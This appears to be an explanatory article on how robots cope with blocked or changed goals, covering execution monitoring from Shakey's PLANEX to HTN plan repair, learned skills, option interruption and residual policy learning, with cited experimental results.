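# How robots adapt when their goals are blocked or changed

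## What does it mean for a robot's goal to be blocked or changed?

A robot in a home, warehouse or laboratory usually has a task from a person and some way to work out how to do it. While it works, objects can slip, doors can close, shelves can fill up, and people can change their minds. Roboticists have built several kinds of methods for coping with such events. The oldest date from the first mobile robots, around 1970, and the newest from the neural networks of the past three years. The methods differ mainly in how much of the original task they keep unchanged.

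### Goals, plans and policies

A *goal* is a condition of the world that the robot's task requires to become true. If a person tells a household robot to put a mug in a cabinet, the goal is that the mug is inside the cabinet. Reaching, grasping and crossing the kitchen are only means to that goal, so if somebody else put the mug away first, the goal would hold and the robot would have nothing left to do. *Subgoals* are intermediate conditions, such as the gripper holding the mug or the cabinet door being open. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should bring the goal about, such as going to the counter, grasping the mug, carrying it to the cabinet and setting it on the shelf.

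Many current robots store no explicit plan. They run a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action. The policy is usually a trained neural network. Engineers often train a policy by imitation, fitting it to recorded demonstrations by people. The main alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they succeed, and updates its policy to favour the actions that led to reward.

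The most important policies at present are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the name to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image and returned a short string of numbers that set the position, angle and opening width of the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. Newer VLAs often output an *action chunk*, a short series of movements that the robot executes before the model uses a new image.

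*When Does Language Matter?* (2026), a study of how VLAs respond to the wording of instructions, gives the standard formula for such a policy:

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *l*)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *o*ₜ is what the robot observes at that step, π is the policy and *l* is the instruction. The formula can represent a kitchen that changes from one step to the next, but not a person who changes their mind, because the instruction has no time index.

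A VLA is often only one layer of a robot's software. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for humanoid robots in which a vision-language model (a network that reads images and text and answers in text) interprets the request, a VLA turns the result into commands, and a third program coordinates the joints. The paper's own system omits the VLA. Its vision-language model instead calls ready-made skills such as picking, placing and opening a drawer.

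Speed is one reason for the layering. Large models reason better but respond too slowly to catch a falling mug. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a system called HiRT, in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast visual policy. This division doubled how often the robot could correct its movements. Its success rate stayed about the same on tasks with a static scene but rose from 48% to 75% on tasks with a changing one.

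### Four disruptions

In *LIBERO-Recover*, a simulation benchmark of how robots recover from their own failures, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the goal as a test, G(*s*, *l*), which equals 1 when the state of the world *s* satisfies the instruction *l*, and 0 otherwise. They call a failure recoverable if the test gives 0 now but some further series of actions would bring it to 1. They designed this for failures that the robot itself has caused, but the same notation can describe other blocked goals and changed goals. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug in the cabinet. If the mug slips or the cabinet door is shut, the test stays the same and the robot can still pass it. If the cabinet is full, the test also stays the same, but there may be no way to pass it. If the person says "put it in the sink instead", the test itself changes, and a mug in the cabinet no longer passes.

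The first case is a slip, in which the robot lifts the mug and it drops from the gripper. The goal and plan are still valid, but one action has failed, so the robot should try again, though not always with the same movement. Liu and colleagues grade failures by how much the robot must correct. If the mug has landed where it stood before, the robot only needs to repeat the grasp. If the mug has turned so that the handle points away, the robot has to grasp it differently. If the mug is lying on its side and cannot go on the shelf like that, the robot must first stand it up.

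Movement control, meaning the VLA or whatever program steers the arm, handles all this. In principle, a VLA doesn't need a separate alarm for a dropped mug, since the next image shows the mug on the counter and the policy computes its next action from that image. But the robot may finish an action chunk first, moving its empty gripper some distance towards the cabinet. VLAs also learn mostly from successful demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a mug on its side may not resemble anything in the training data. Engineers can retrain the policy on such cases, or leave it unchanged and train a residual policy, a learned correction that they add to its output. Huh and colleagues build retries into the skills themselves, so that the layer above need not handle every small slip.

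Now suppose the grip holds but the cabinet door is shut, so adjusting the grasp won't help. The goal hasn't changed, but the plan went straight from carrying the mug to placing it, and the robot must now open the door in between. A robot with one arm will have to put the mug down first. That temporarily moves it further from the goal, so a policy that only moves the mug closer to the shelf would never do it. The *planner*, the part of the software that chooses and orders subgoals, handles this. It can compute a new plan from the current state (*replanning*) or change only the broken part and keep the rest (*plan repair*).

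In some recent robots, the planner is a trained network. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes one with two levels, in which the upper level selects the subtask to do now and the lower level determines how to carry it out. When the upper level's output changes from placing the mug to opening the door, the lower level begins the new subtask. *Physical AI* adds that people can easily read and correct subgoals expressed in words, but the system needs feedback from execution to detect when its descriptions no longer match the world. Without that feedback, a planner that has recorded a closed door as open will keep commanding the arm to place the mug.

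A full cabinet is a different problem because the arm works and the door is open, but there is no room for the mug. A planner can search for a plan and find none, but that doesn't determine what the robot should do next. It could leave the mug beside the cabinet, use another shelf, take something out to make space, or go back and ask. The right choice depends on why the person wanted the mug put away, which the instruction didn't mention. To handle this well, the robot needs a way to choose or negotiate another goal. Researchers call this goal reasoning, which means deliberating about which goal to pursue rather than how to reach it.

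Many robots have no such component, and the sensible substitute is to stop and get help from a person. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a VLA-driven robot whose model assesses whether it can carry out the task. If its uncertainty is too high, the robot halts until someone helps. The researchers then work through the difficult movement with the robot and use the new data for further training. The robot is responding to uncertainty about how to proceed, which is a broader condition than an unreachable goal. It does not have to work out that the cabinet is full, because it hands the whole problem, including the goal, to a person.

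Whether a goal is unreachable or only the way to it is blocked also depends on what the robot can do and what it is allowed to do. A shut door is an obstacle to a robot that can pull handles, but it puts the goal out of reach for one that can't. The full cabinet is only an obstacle if the robot has permission to rearrange the shelves. In the same kitchen, one robot may need to plan another way to reach its goal, while another may need to talk to a person.

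In the last case, the person changes the goal even though nothing has gone wrong. The robot is halfway to the cabinet with the mug when the person says "put it in the sink instead". This is an *instruction switch*, in which a new instruction replaces the old one while the robot is still carrying out the old one. The robot should drop the old goal as well as adopt the new one. It should abandon any steps that served only to put the mug in the cabinet, including movements left in the current action chunk, and keep whatever still helps, such as its grip on the mug. It may also need to tidy up, for example by closing a cabinet door it had opened.

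A robot receives a changed goal through its instruction input, the part of the software that takes in what people say and passes it on. If that part reads the instruction only once, at the start, the change never reaches the later layers. *Hi Robot* (2025) presents a two-level system that the user can interrupt at any point, even to change the task entirely. An interruption makes the upper level recompute the lower level's command without waiting for its next scheduled turn. The user can also just suspend a task, by saying "leave it alone" and later signaling that the robot may return to its previous command. If the robot is taking a mug to the cabinet, "wait a moment" and "put it in the sink instead" should both stop the trip, but the robot should keep the old goal only after the first.

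### Where execution monitoring came from

The earliest planning programs for robots did not need these distinctions, because their designers assumed that most of the disruptions would not happen. The best known is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which researchers at the institute wrote for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. STRIPS represents an action by three lists: the conditions that must hold before it, the statements it makes false and the statements it makes true. "Place the mug in the cabinet" would require a mug in the gripper and an open door. It would delete "the mug is in the gripper" and add "the mug is in the cabinet". *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how the program works back from the goal. It looks for an action that would add the missing statement, and if that action's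 conditions do not yet hold, they become a subgoal and the search repeats.

*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists the assumptions behind STRIPS: only one action could occur at a time, actions were in effect instantaneous, and nothing changed except through the planned actions. The goal was also fixed. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) had already described the kind of plan the field usually produced as "simple", meaning a linear sequence of actions by a single robot to achieve a single goal in a static environment.

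Shakey's environment was not static. Fikes and Nilsson recall that when the robot executed a plan, the result often differed from what its planner had predicted, because of errors in the stored description of the rooms, in the robot's movements, or in both. Their group therefore added an *execution monitor*, a program that checks after each step whether the plan is still on track. There had been little reason to build one before, because most earlier work on problem solving dealt with chess, puzzles and proofs, where a move always does what the rules prescribe.

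The real state of a room will almost never match the predicted state exactly, and most of the differences are harmless. For each point in the plan, the monitor, PLANEX, therefore computes a *kernel*, the set of statements that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action it tests the kernels in reverse order, starting from the goal, and acts on the first one that is true. With the mug, the procedure would run roughly as follows. If the mug is in the cabinet, the robot stops. If the robot is at the open cabinet with the mug in its gripper, it places the mug inside. If it is at the counter with an empty gripper and the mug within reach, it grasps the mug. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls the planner. A dropped mug needs no special rule, because the first true kernel is then the one before the grasp, and the robot grasps again.

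Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a longer case. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its stored description contains three errors: one box is in the wrong place, another is left out, and a closed door is listed as open. On the way to the first box, the robot bumps into the one left out, backs off, photographs it, adds it to the description and tries again. It then finds that the first box is not where the description placed it. The corrected description shows that box already next to the second, so the monitor skips the step of pushing it there. At the closed door, no kernel is true any longer. STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and once the detour has brought the third box into the right room, the original plan resumes at its last step. Fikes presents this as an anticipated scenario, not a record of a run, so it is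 evidence of what the design allows but not of how often Shakey managed it.

Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field, points out that PLANEX can loop forever. If the description of an action is wrong, so that the action never has its listed effect, the monitor will find the same kernel true each time and order the same action again. A robot whose gripper is too weak for the mug would keep trying to grasp it. Retrying makes sense after a slip but not when the action is impossible, and the robot can't tell which has happened from a single failed attempt. Fritz therefore puts a diagnosis stage between noticing a discrepancy and acting on it. The survey also names three sources of discrepancy: errors in the model, unexpected outside events and, "more subtle", a change of objective. PLANEX dealt with the first two. Its algorithm can report success, execute a step or ask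 for a new plan, but it cannot replace its original goal.

Later designers assigned the different responses to different layers. In the ATLANTIS architecture, as diagrammed in Kaminka's lecture notes, a controller reports success or failure to a sequencer, which requests new plans from a deliberator. HomeBody (2026) passes similar messages but uses a vision-language model in place of the deliberator. Each skill returns its outcome, and the model revises its next decision when an action has failed.

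How well does each of these responses work on today's robots, and what does a successful response show about the system that makes it? PLANEX complicates the second question. Using a table of statements and a theorem prover, it had both persistence (it came back towards the goal after a disturbance) and plasticity (it could reach the goal by another route).

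## How does a robot find another way to the same goal?

Planners still describe actions much as STRIPS did. An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment.

STRIPS searched through single actions, which becomes slow when the task is long and there are many actions to choose from. *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) observes that planners given only a domain's actions rarely scale to complex, real-world problems. One remedy is to tell the planner how a person would break the task up.

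### Breaking a task into smaller ones

*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning starts from a *compound task*, an activity such as storing the mug that the robot can't execute directly. A *method* describes one way to do a compound task. It has preconditions and a list of subtasks, some of which may also be compound. The planner keeps applying methods until only *primitive actions* remain, which the robot can execute. A task can have several methods, so the planner can try another when something goes wrong.

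Suppose a robot with one arm has to store the mug in a cabinet with two doors that open onto the same shelf. Its designers might supply these methods:

| Compound task | Method | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the mug | Fetch and deliver | None | Fetch the mug; deliver the mug |
| Fetch the mug | From the counter | The mug is on the counter | Go to the counter; grasp the mug |
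| Deliver the mug | Left side | The gripper holds the mug | Carry the mug to the left door; load through the left door |
| Deliver the mug | Right side | The gripper holds the mug | Carry the mug to the right door; load through the right door |
| Load through a door | Directly | That door is open | Place the mug on the shelf |
| Load through a door | Open it first | That door is shut | Set the mug down; open the door; grasp the mug; place the mug on the shelf |

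If both doors are open at the start, the planner can produce a plan of four actions: go to the counter, grasp the mug, carry it to the left door and place it on the shelf. It also keeps the *decomposition tree* that led to these actions. In that tree, placing the mug comes from loading it through the left door, which comes from delivering it, which comes from storing it.

Now somebody shuts the left door while the robot is carrying the mug. Placing the mug requires an open door, so that action's precondition fails. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs that repair such plans. One of them, IPyHOPPER, would return to the task that produced the action, which is loading through the left door, and plan it again from the current state. The direct method no longer applies, but the other one does, so the robot would set the mug down,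 open the door, pick the mug up again and place it. Everything above that task in the tree would stay the same.

If the door has also jammed, IPyHOPPER climbs a level only after both methods for loading through it have failed. It returns to the task of delivering the mug and tries the right side. If the right door has jammed too, it climbs to the root of the tree, the task of storing the mug, which has no other method. IPyHOPPER has then found no repair, and the robot needs another goal or a person to ask.

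After each substitution, IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan, because a local change can break a later step. If the robot would now set the mug down where it later needs to put a plate, the simulation fails at the plate step, and IPyHOPPER starts a new repair there.

A local repair can take more actions than necessary. With only the left door shut, the robot could have walked to the open right door and placed the mug there in two actions. The repair takes four because the program found a method that worked before it considered the other door. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which applies IPyHOPPER to disrupted travel itineraries, notes that its way of reusing a plan does not guarantee the fewest edits.

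### Comparing expected facts with observed ones

None of this starts until the robot notices the door. The planner can work out what the robot should find at each point, because an action's effects determine the next state:

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − *D*) ∪ *A*

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, *D* is the set of facts the action makes false, and *A* is the set it makes true. Applying the formula once per action gives the expected state after every step. In the architecture that Shivashankar and colleagues discuss, the planner outputs a plan and a list of expectations, which a discrepancy detector compares with what the robot observes.

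A robot doesn't need to change its plan just because the world differs from what it expected. Zaidins and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, where the observed state differs from the expected one, from a predicted failure, where a remaining task can no longer go ahead. A chair moved at the far end of the kitchen is only an anomaly. A shut door is also a predicted failure if the robot still has to place the mug through it.

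*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) uses *causal links* to find predicted failures quickly. Its program, SHOPFIXER, stores a triple for each fact that the plan relies on: the action that made the fact true, the fact itself, and the task that needs it. For example, one link would contain grasping the mug, "the gripper holds the mug", and placing the mug. If the mug slips, SHOPFIXER looks up that fact and goes to the first task that depends on it. PLANEX's kernels also listed the facts that the rest of the plan needed, but a causal link records which task needs each one. With up-to-date facts about the door, the robot can detect that its plan is broken while it is still halfway across the kitchen.

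The links can raise false alarms. Suppose a task needs either the left or the right door open, and both are. SHOPFIXER stores a link for only one of them, so if somebody shuts that door, it will treat the task as broken even though the other door is still open. Goldman and colleagues accept this because an exact check could require solving very hard logical problems. The false alarms cause some unnecessary planning, but the program doesn't miss real failures.

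IPyHOPPER does without the links and simulates the remaining actions after a disturbance. It checks only the preconditions of those actions, whereas SHOPFIXER also treats a plan as broken if the precondition of a method fails. Suppose the designers allowed the left-side method only while nobody is standing at the left door. If someone steps in front of that door after the robot has planned, every movement may still be physically possible, in which case IPyHOPPER would find nothing to repair. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can, and some that SHOPFIXER cannot. Designers who use method preconditions to express rules about safety or manners therefore have a reason to prefer SHOPFIXER's stricter check.

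### Repairing a plan or starting again

Replanning from scratch is simpler to program than repair, and it can find a better route that a local repair would miss, such as one through the open right door. However, the planner must re-solve the parts of the task that the disturbance didn't affect.

Replanning can also produce a very different plan. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argue in *Plan stability* that a new plan should stay close to the old one. They found that repairing the existing plan was faster than replanning and required fewer revisions. Goldman and colleagues give a practical reason for stability: people find it confusing when a trivial upset leads to a radically different plan. Goldman's group tested SHOPFIXER and an extended version of the earlier repair program on over 700 planning and repair problems from three standard domains. Repair again needed less computation than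 replanning and preserved more of the original plan.

These are averages over benchmark problems, and repair is not guaranteed to be faster than planning from scratch. In the worst case, the program tries every local fix, climbs to the root of the tree and plans the whole task anyway, so the failed attempts add computation. A repaired plan is also not necessarily the one closest to the old plan. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* introduces what it describes as the first approach that guarantees a plan as close as possible to the old one.

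Zaidins and colleagues compared how often IPyHOPPER, SHOPFIXER and a third program, REWRITE, could repair a plan. REWRITE modifies the planning problem so that any new plan must begin with exactly the actions the robot has already executed, then passes it to an ordinary planner. The tests covered planetary rovers, satellites that photograph targets, and a factory filling orders. In each run, they inserted one random disturbance at a random point in the plan and gave each program 300 seconds to find a repair.

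On the satellite problems, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER repaired every plan, while REWRITE repaired between 60% and 85%. In one case that REWRITE could not repair, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at its target. The methods for this domain always put an observation between two calibrations, so they cannot generate a plan with two in a row, and REWRITE correctly reported that no valid plan existed. The other two programs treated the preparation as a failed task and repeated it. Whether a robot may retry a step therefore depends partly on how its designers define a repair.

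The rover problems were harder. SHOPFIXER left 35 unrepaired and IPyHOPPER left 97, of which 78 were timeouts. When IPyHOPPER reaches a dead end, it undoes its most recent decision, then the one before, even if they had nothing to do with the failure. SHOPFIXER can jump straight back to a relevant decision. The bookkeeping this requires doesn't help on small problems, where IPyHOPPER was generally faster. On the last rover problem, SHOPFIXER succeeded in every run and IPyHOPPER in 36% of them.

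Some rover problems had no solution because the disturbance had cut the map into parts that the rovers could no longer travel between. In the factory domain, the experimenters found before running anything that many disturbances made the task impossible, because nobody had written an action to undo their consequences. They had to add one, which reset an order from "started" to "waiting". Zaidins and colleagues say that such missing actions are common, since the people who write planning domains usually don't design them for recovery.

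A planner can only find routes that it can express in the actions and facts it was given, and an HTN planner also needs suitable methods. If the designers had left the last row out of the mug table, the robot would still have an action that could open the door, but no method would mention that action, so the planner would never use it. It would send the robot to the right door or report failure. Shivashankar and colleagues stress how sensitive HTN planners are to missing or incorrect methods. They recall that the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, an early HTN planner, because its developers had made an error in the methods for one domain.

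Their own solution is a *hierarchical goal network*, in which methods break goals into subgoals rather than tasks into subtasks. When no method applies, the planner links actions by their effects. It could then find the action of opening the door, because that action makes "the door is open" true. This makes up for missing methods but not for missing actions. If a chair is blocking the door and the robot has no action for moving chairs, it can't plan to move the chair, even if its arm is strong enough.

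### A bridge back to the remaining plan

The benchmark programs treat "grasp the mug" as a single symbol. A physical robot also needs a position for its fingers and a path for its arm that doesn't hit anything. *Task and motion planning* searches for the sequence of actions and these geometric details together, which takes much longer. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for a large problem in a realistic simulation at tens to hundreds of seconds, so a robot that replans from scratch after every surprise may spend most of its time standing still.

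Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, reduce the work of replanning by keeping whatever part of the old plan still works and searching for a short *bridge* to it. Their robots encounter properties that a camera can't show, such as whether a drawer is locked or a pen has ink. The planner starts by assuming that the drawer will open and the pen will write, and it includes an action to test each assumption.

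In one example, the robot has to put every movable object on a mat, but it has no information about whether a mug and a can are movable. It pushes the mug, which doesn't budge. The system then deletes the planned steps for picking up, carrying and placing the mug, along with several arm movements that would now collide with it. The next remaining action is to push the can, but the arm is not in the right position to start. The system therefore uses the planner to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the preconditions of that push hold. A single movement of the empty arm is enough, so the system inserts it before the remaining actions and continues execution.

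If the planner can't reach the next surviving action, it tries the one after that, and so on through the plan. Each attempt may take up to 120 seconds. The planner plans the whole task again only if all of these attempts fail. A query for the whole task may take 400 seconds, with up to three attempts or 900 seconds in total. Shakey could also rejoin its old plan after a detour, but its PLANEX program searched backward from the end of the plan for a place to resume, whereas Yuan and Holladay's system starts with the nearest surviving action.

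They compared it in simulation with a version that replanned from scratch after every mismatch. Each of the four kinds of task had an easy version with two or three objects and a hard version with four to six. The table gives the number of completed trials out of 20.

| Property the robot must test | Easy: bridge | Easy: replan from scratch | Hard: bridge | Hard: replan from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
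| Is the object movable? | 18 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Does the pen have ink? | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Does the drawer open? | 19 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Is the container empty? | 20 | 19 | 19 | 13 |

The bridge system completed 152 of 160 trials and the baseline completed 145. Most of the difference came from the hard container task, and the bridge system had no advantage on the easy tasks. Its advantage in speed was more consistent. By rejoining its old plan instead of planning again, it was faster overall in seven of the eight settings. In the hard container trials that both systems completed, planning during execution took an average of 22 seconds with bridges and 237 seconds without. However, the bridge system often executed more actions. In the easy test of movable objects, it used about 22 actions, compared with 17 for the baseline.

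In the 152 successful trials, the system fell back on global replanning only 14 times. This happened mainly near the end of a task, when few actions remained and the system had few places to rejoin the plan. The count leaves out the eight failed trials, which may have included more fallbacks.

Yuan and Holladay also tested disturbances unrelated to the hidden properties. They moved an object to a random place during execution, or made some of the robot's attempts to pick things up fail. The system completed the easy container task 10 out of 10 times across both conditions. On a physical arm, they demonstrated three scenes with two objects each, which is too few to give a success rate. They did not compare the system with other planners that reuse old plans, so the results show an advantage over starting again but not over other ways of repairing a plan.

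A robot could also complete a trial by doing a reduced task. When the mug turned out to be immovable, a rule in the system removed it from the goal, and the robot succeeded by putting only the can on the mat. Unlike finding a bridge, which changes only the route, this rule changed the goal.

### Replanning with learned skills

In all these systems, people wrote down the actions and facts. In SymSkill, by Shao and colleagues, the robot learns them from demonstrations, along with the movements. SymSkill records the positions of the gripper and the objects while a person moves things around. It splits the recording whenever an object starts or stops moving and looks for relative positions that recur, such as a lid resting on a pan. Each recurring arrangement becomes a fact that is either true or false. The facts that held before every demonstration of a movement become its preconditions, and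 the facts that changed every time become its effects. For each movement, the system also fits a controller, called a *skill*, that steers the gripper towards its target from wherever it is.

Each skill can correct its own path, so the planner only has to choose the order of the skills, which takes less than a tenth of a second. While a skill is running, SymSkill's monitor checks the *maintain conditions*, facts that must stay true throughout, such as the lid remaining in the gripper. When the skill ends, the monitor checks whether the expected effects have occurred. If either check fails, SymSkill replans from the current state.

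Replanning alone could produce the same failed movement again, so SymSkill also shifts the target of the skill it identifies as the likely cause. If the robot loses an object on the way, the system attributes the loss to the earlier grasp and picks a slightly different one. If a movement finishes without the expected result, the system changes that movement's target. This addresses the endless loop that Fritz pointed out in PLANEX.

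Shao and colleagues tested this on 12 short kitchen tasks in simulation, with ten trials each. The average success rate was 85%, compared with 65% when they switched off monitoring and replanning. Monitoring and replanning helped most where a grasp could fail partway through. When the robot had to move an object from a cabinet to a counter, they raised success from 40% to 100%, but they made no difference to opening a drawer, which the robot did in every trial either way.

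In one test, a physical robot arm responded to changes at different levels. The robot had learned from about five minutes of a person playing with a pan, its lid, a banana and some plates. Its goal was to get the banana onto a plate. When the experimenters put the lid back on the pan, the planner had to add steps to remove it. When they moved the plate, the robot did not need to replan, because the skill steers relative to the plate. When they added an obstacle, the controller bent the path around it. A motion-capture system tracked the objects, so the robot did not have to judge from camera images whether the lid was on.

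The planner is still limited when the robot learns the facts, because the robot can learn only what the demonstrations contain. One learned skill picks up an object from a red plate. In every demonstration, the object also happened to count as being in a container, so SymSkill made that a precondition. If a banana were on the red plate but did not count as being in a container, the planner would reject the grasp even though the arm could perform it.

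In the doctoral dissertation *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), by contrast, people specify the facts and a network learns to predict them. Each skill in the system, PACTS, is a policy that outputs an action chunk and a forecast of which facts will hold at each step. A fact counts as true if its forecast is above 0.5. The planner uses these values as its current state, and each new observation leads to a new forecast.

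The test took place in a simulated two-dimensional world where a barrier separates two blocks from their destinations, and the robot presses a button to open a door in the barrier. The goal was to align one of the blocks, which is only part of what the demonstrations had shown. The planner chose two skills, opening the door and then aligning the block. After the robot had started on the block, the experimenters closed the door. The forecasts changed, the planner called the door-opening skill again, and the robot went back to aligning the block. Nobody had to retrain the skills or write a special rule for a door that closes mid-task.

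Quartey illustrates this with a single run and reports no recovery rate, so the mechanism can work, but its reliability is unknown. It depends on the forecasts, because if the network kept predicting an open door, the planner would have no other information to correct the error. In the best configuration on this world's full task, where a single policy did everything without a planner, the predicted facts were 94% accurate, compared with 79% for a separate network that predicted only facts. Adding the forecasts did not make the robot's movements worse there. On two more realistic manipulation tasks, the results were mixed, and a policy without forecasts performed better in some configurations.

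### When to interrupt a skill

A planner interrupts a skill when a fact the skill depends on becomes false. In reinforcement learning, the decision can instead depend on whether the robot expects more reward from continuing or from stopping. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) represents a skill as an *option* with three parts: the states in which the robot may start it, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the robot may start an option for opening a door if a door is present. Following the policy, it reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the robot recognises that the door is open. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option.

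Normally the robot follows an option until it terminates. Sutton and colleagues ask what happens if the robot reconsiders at every step. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the total reward that it can expect in state *s* if it continues option *o* to its end and follows μ afterwards. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward it can expect if it stops now and lets μ choose afresh:

*V*(*s*) = Σ μ(*s*, *q*) *Q*(*s*, *q*)

The sum runs over all options *q* available in *s*, and μ(*s*, *q*) is the probability that the policy chooses *q*. The rule is to interrupt the current option *o* whenever *Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

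Suppose the robot loses one point each second until the mug is in the cabinet, and the door shuts while the robot is carrying the mug. If finishing the current option and then dealing with the door would take 50 seconds, *Q* is −50. If the robot chose again now, it would open the door straight away and finish in 35 seconds, so *V* is −35. The robot should interrupt the current option because *V* is higher than *Q*.

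Sutton and colleagues prove that a policy with this rule is at least as good as the original one from every starting state, and strictly better from any state where an interruption has some chance of occurring. If the robot applies the rule during one option only and then returns to its old policy for good, the rule makes a difference only on runs where it triggers. At that moment the robot exchanges *Q* for *V*, which is larger by definition, so using the rule once can't reduce the expected reward. The same reasoning applies to every later option, so using the rule all the time can't reduce the reward either.

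Robots often have a set of ready-made controllers, but switching between them is a hard problem. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, starts from this problem. In one of its simulations, a traveller crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a different landmark. The best route that always reaches one landmark before turning to the next takes 600 steps. If the traveller can interrupt a controller and turn as soon as the next landmark becomes the better target, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425. Interrupting takes almost no extra computation, because the planner has already worked out the values it compares.

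The proof assumes that the values are correct. If a robot has estimated them in a kitchen where the doors always stayed open, its estimates for a shut door may be badly wrong. If its state doesn't include the door, the values won't change when the door shuts, and the robot will carry on as before. As with the planner, the robot can't respond to a change it can't represent. Interruption also doesn't change what happens within each option. The robot can stop a poor grasp early and start another skill, but if every available skill closes the fingers a centimetre too far to the left, it still won't pick up the mug.

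## How can a trained policy be corrected without retraining it?

*Residual policy learning* keeps the existing controller or trained policy fixed and trains a second, usually much smaller network to add corrections to its actions. Roboticists call the fixed part the *base policy*. If a gripper always closes a centimetre too far to the left, for example, the second network can learn to move it a centimetre to the right. The base policy may have billions of weights, and retraining it on new demonstrations to fix such a small error is expensive and can spoil movements that already work.

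### Adding a correction

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write the robot's action as a sum:

*a* = π(*s*) + *f*(*s*, θ)

Here *s* is the current state, π(*s*) is the base policy's action, *f* is the learned correction, computed by a small network with weights θ, and *a* is the action the robot executes.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 10 cm. Its base policy commands a push of 10 cm, which is right for a light block. But this block is heavy, so the arm gives way a little under the load and the block moves only 8 cm. If the block always moves 80% of the commanded distance, the robot has to command 12.5 cm. The base policy still outputs 10 cm, and the correction adds the other 2.5 cm. Adding only the missing 2 cm would move the block 9.6 cm, which is 80% of 12 cm.

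Nobody has to tell the robot about the 80%. It tries different corrections and learns from the reward. Silver and colleagues use a common kind of reinforcement learning that trains two networks. The *actor* outputs an action, which in this case is the correction. The *critic* estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the robot can expect if it executes *a* in state *s*. Training changes θ in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, and the chain rule gives that direction:

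∂*Q*/∂θ = ∂*Q*/∂*a* × ∂*a*/∂θ = ∂*Q*/∂*a* × ∂*f*/∂θ

The last step works because π(*s*) doesn't contain θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. Training therefore needs the base policy's output but not its derivative. In the block example, the critic only has to indicate that a slightly longer push would earn more reward. The base policy's 10 cm could come from a neural network, a formula or a table. One base policy in the paper is a table. It looks up the most similar of 500 stored states and repeats the action stored there, an operation with no useful derivative.

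The same idea has a second description, in which the base policy is part of the small network's environment. Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′. For a correction *c*, the small network faces these probabilities instead:

*T*ʳ(*s*, *c*, *s*′) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*) + *c*, *s*′)

Learning the correction is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms apply. One reason to keep the base policy fixed is that changing it would change the environment while the correction was still adapting to it.

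A new network normally starts with random weights, and random corrections would disturb a good base policy from the first movement. Silver and colleagues therefore set the last layer's weights to zero at the start. The correction is then zero in every state, so the robot at first behaves exactly like the base policy. The earlier layers keep their random weights, so they turn different observations into different signals, which the last layer can learn to use.

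The zero start doesn't protect the robot for long if the critic is also untrained. The critic's estimates are arbitrary at first, so the first updates may push the actor towards worse actions. Silver and colleagues first train only the critic, until its prediction error falls below a threshold. In their experiments, success still dipped early in training, then recovered. A stricter threshold made the dip smaller but hardly changed how long training took.

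*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) shows that retraining a policy with an untrained critic can damage skills the policy already had. Before retraining, the policy could stack one cube on another. After 100 updates, the robot still picked up the cube but no longer placed it accurately, and after 200 it struggled to grasp it at all. If the base policy is kept fixed, bad updates can damage only the correction, which engineers can always switch off.

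### The first experiments

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They chose base policies that were flawed in different ways. The table gives approximate success rates for five of the tasks.

| Task | Weakness of the base policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | Plans quickly but coarsely | 50% | 100% |
| Push a slippery cube to a target | Expects about five times as much friction | 45% | 100% |
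| Pick up a cube and move it to a target | Overshoots and oscillates | 50% | 100% |
| Drag a cube with a hook, using noisy sensors | Relies on exact positions | 15% | 80% |
| Drag varied objects with a hook across a bumpy table | Expects a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% |

In the sixth task, a seven-joint arm pushed a cylinder. The base policy was the lookup table, which the group had built from a slower controller. The corrected policy outperformed both the table and the controller.

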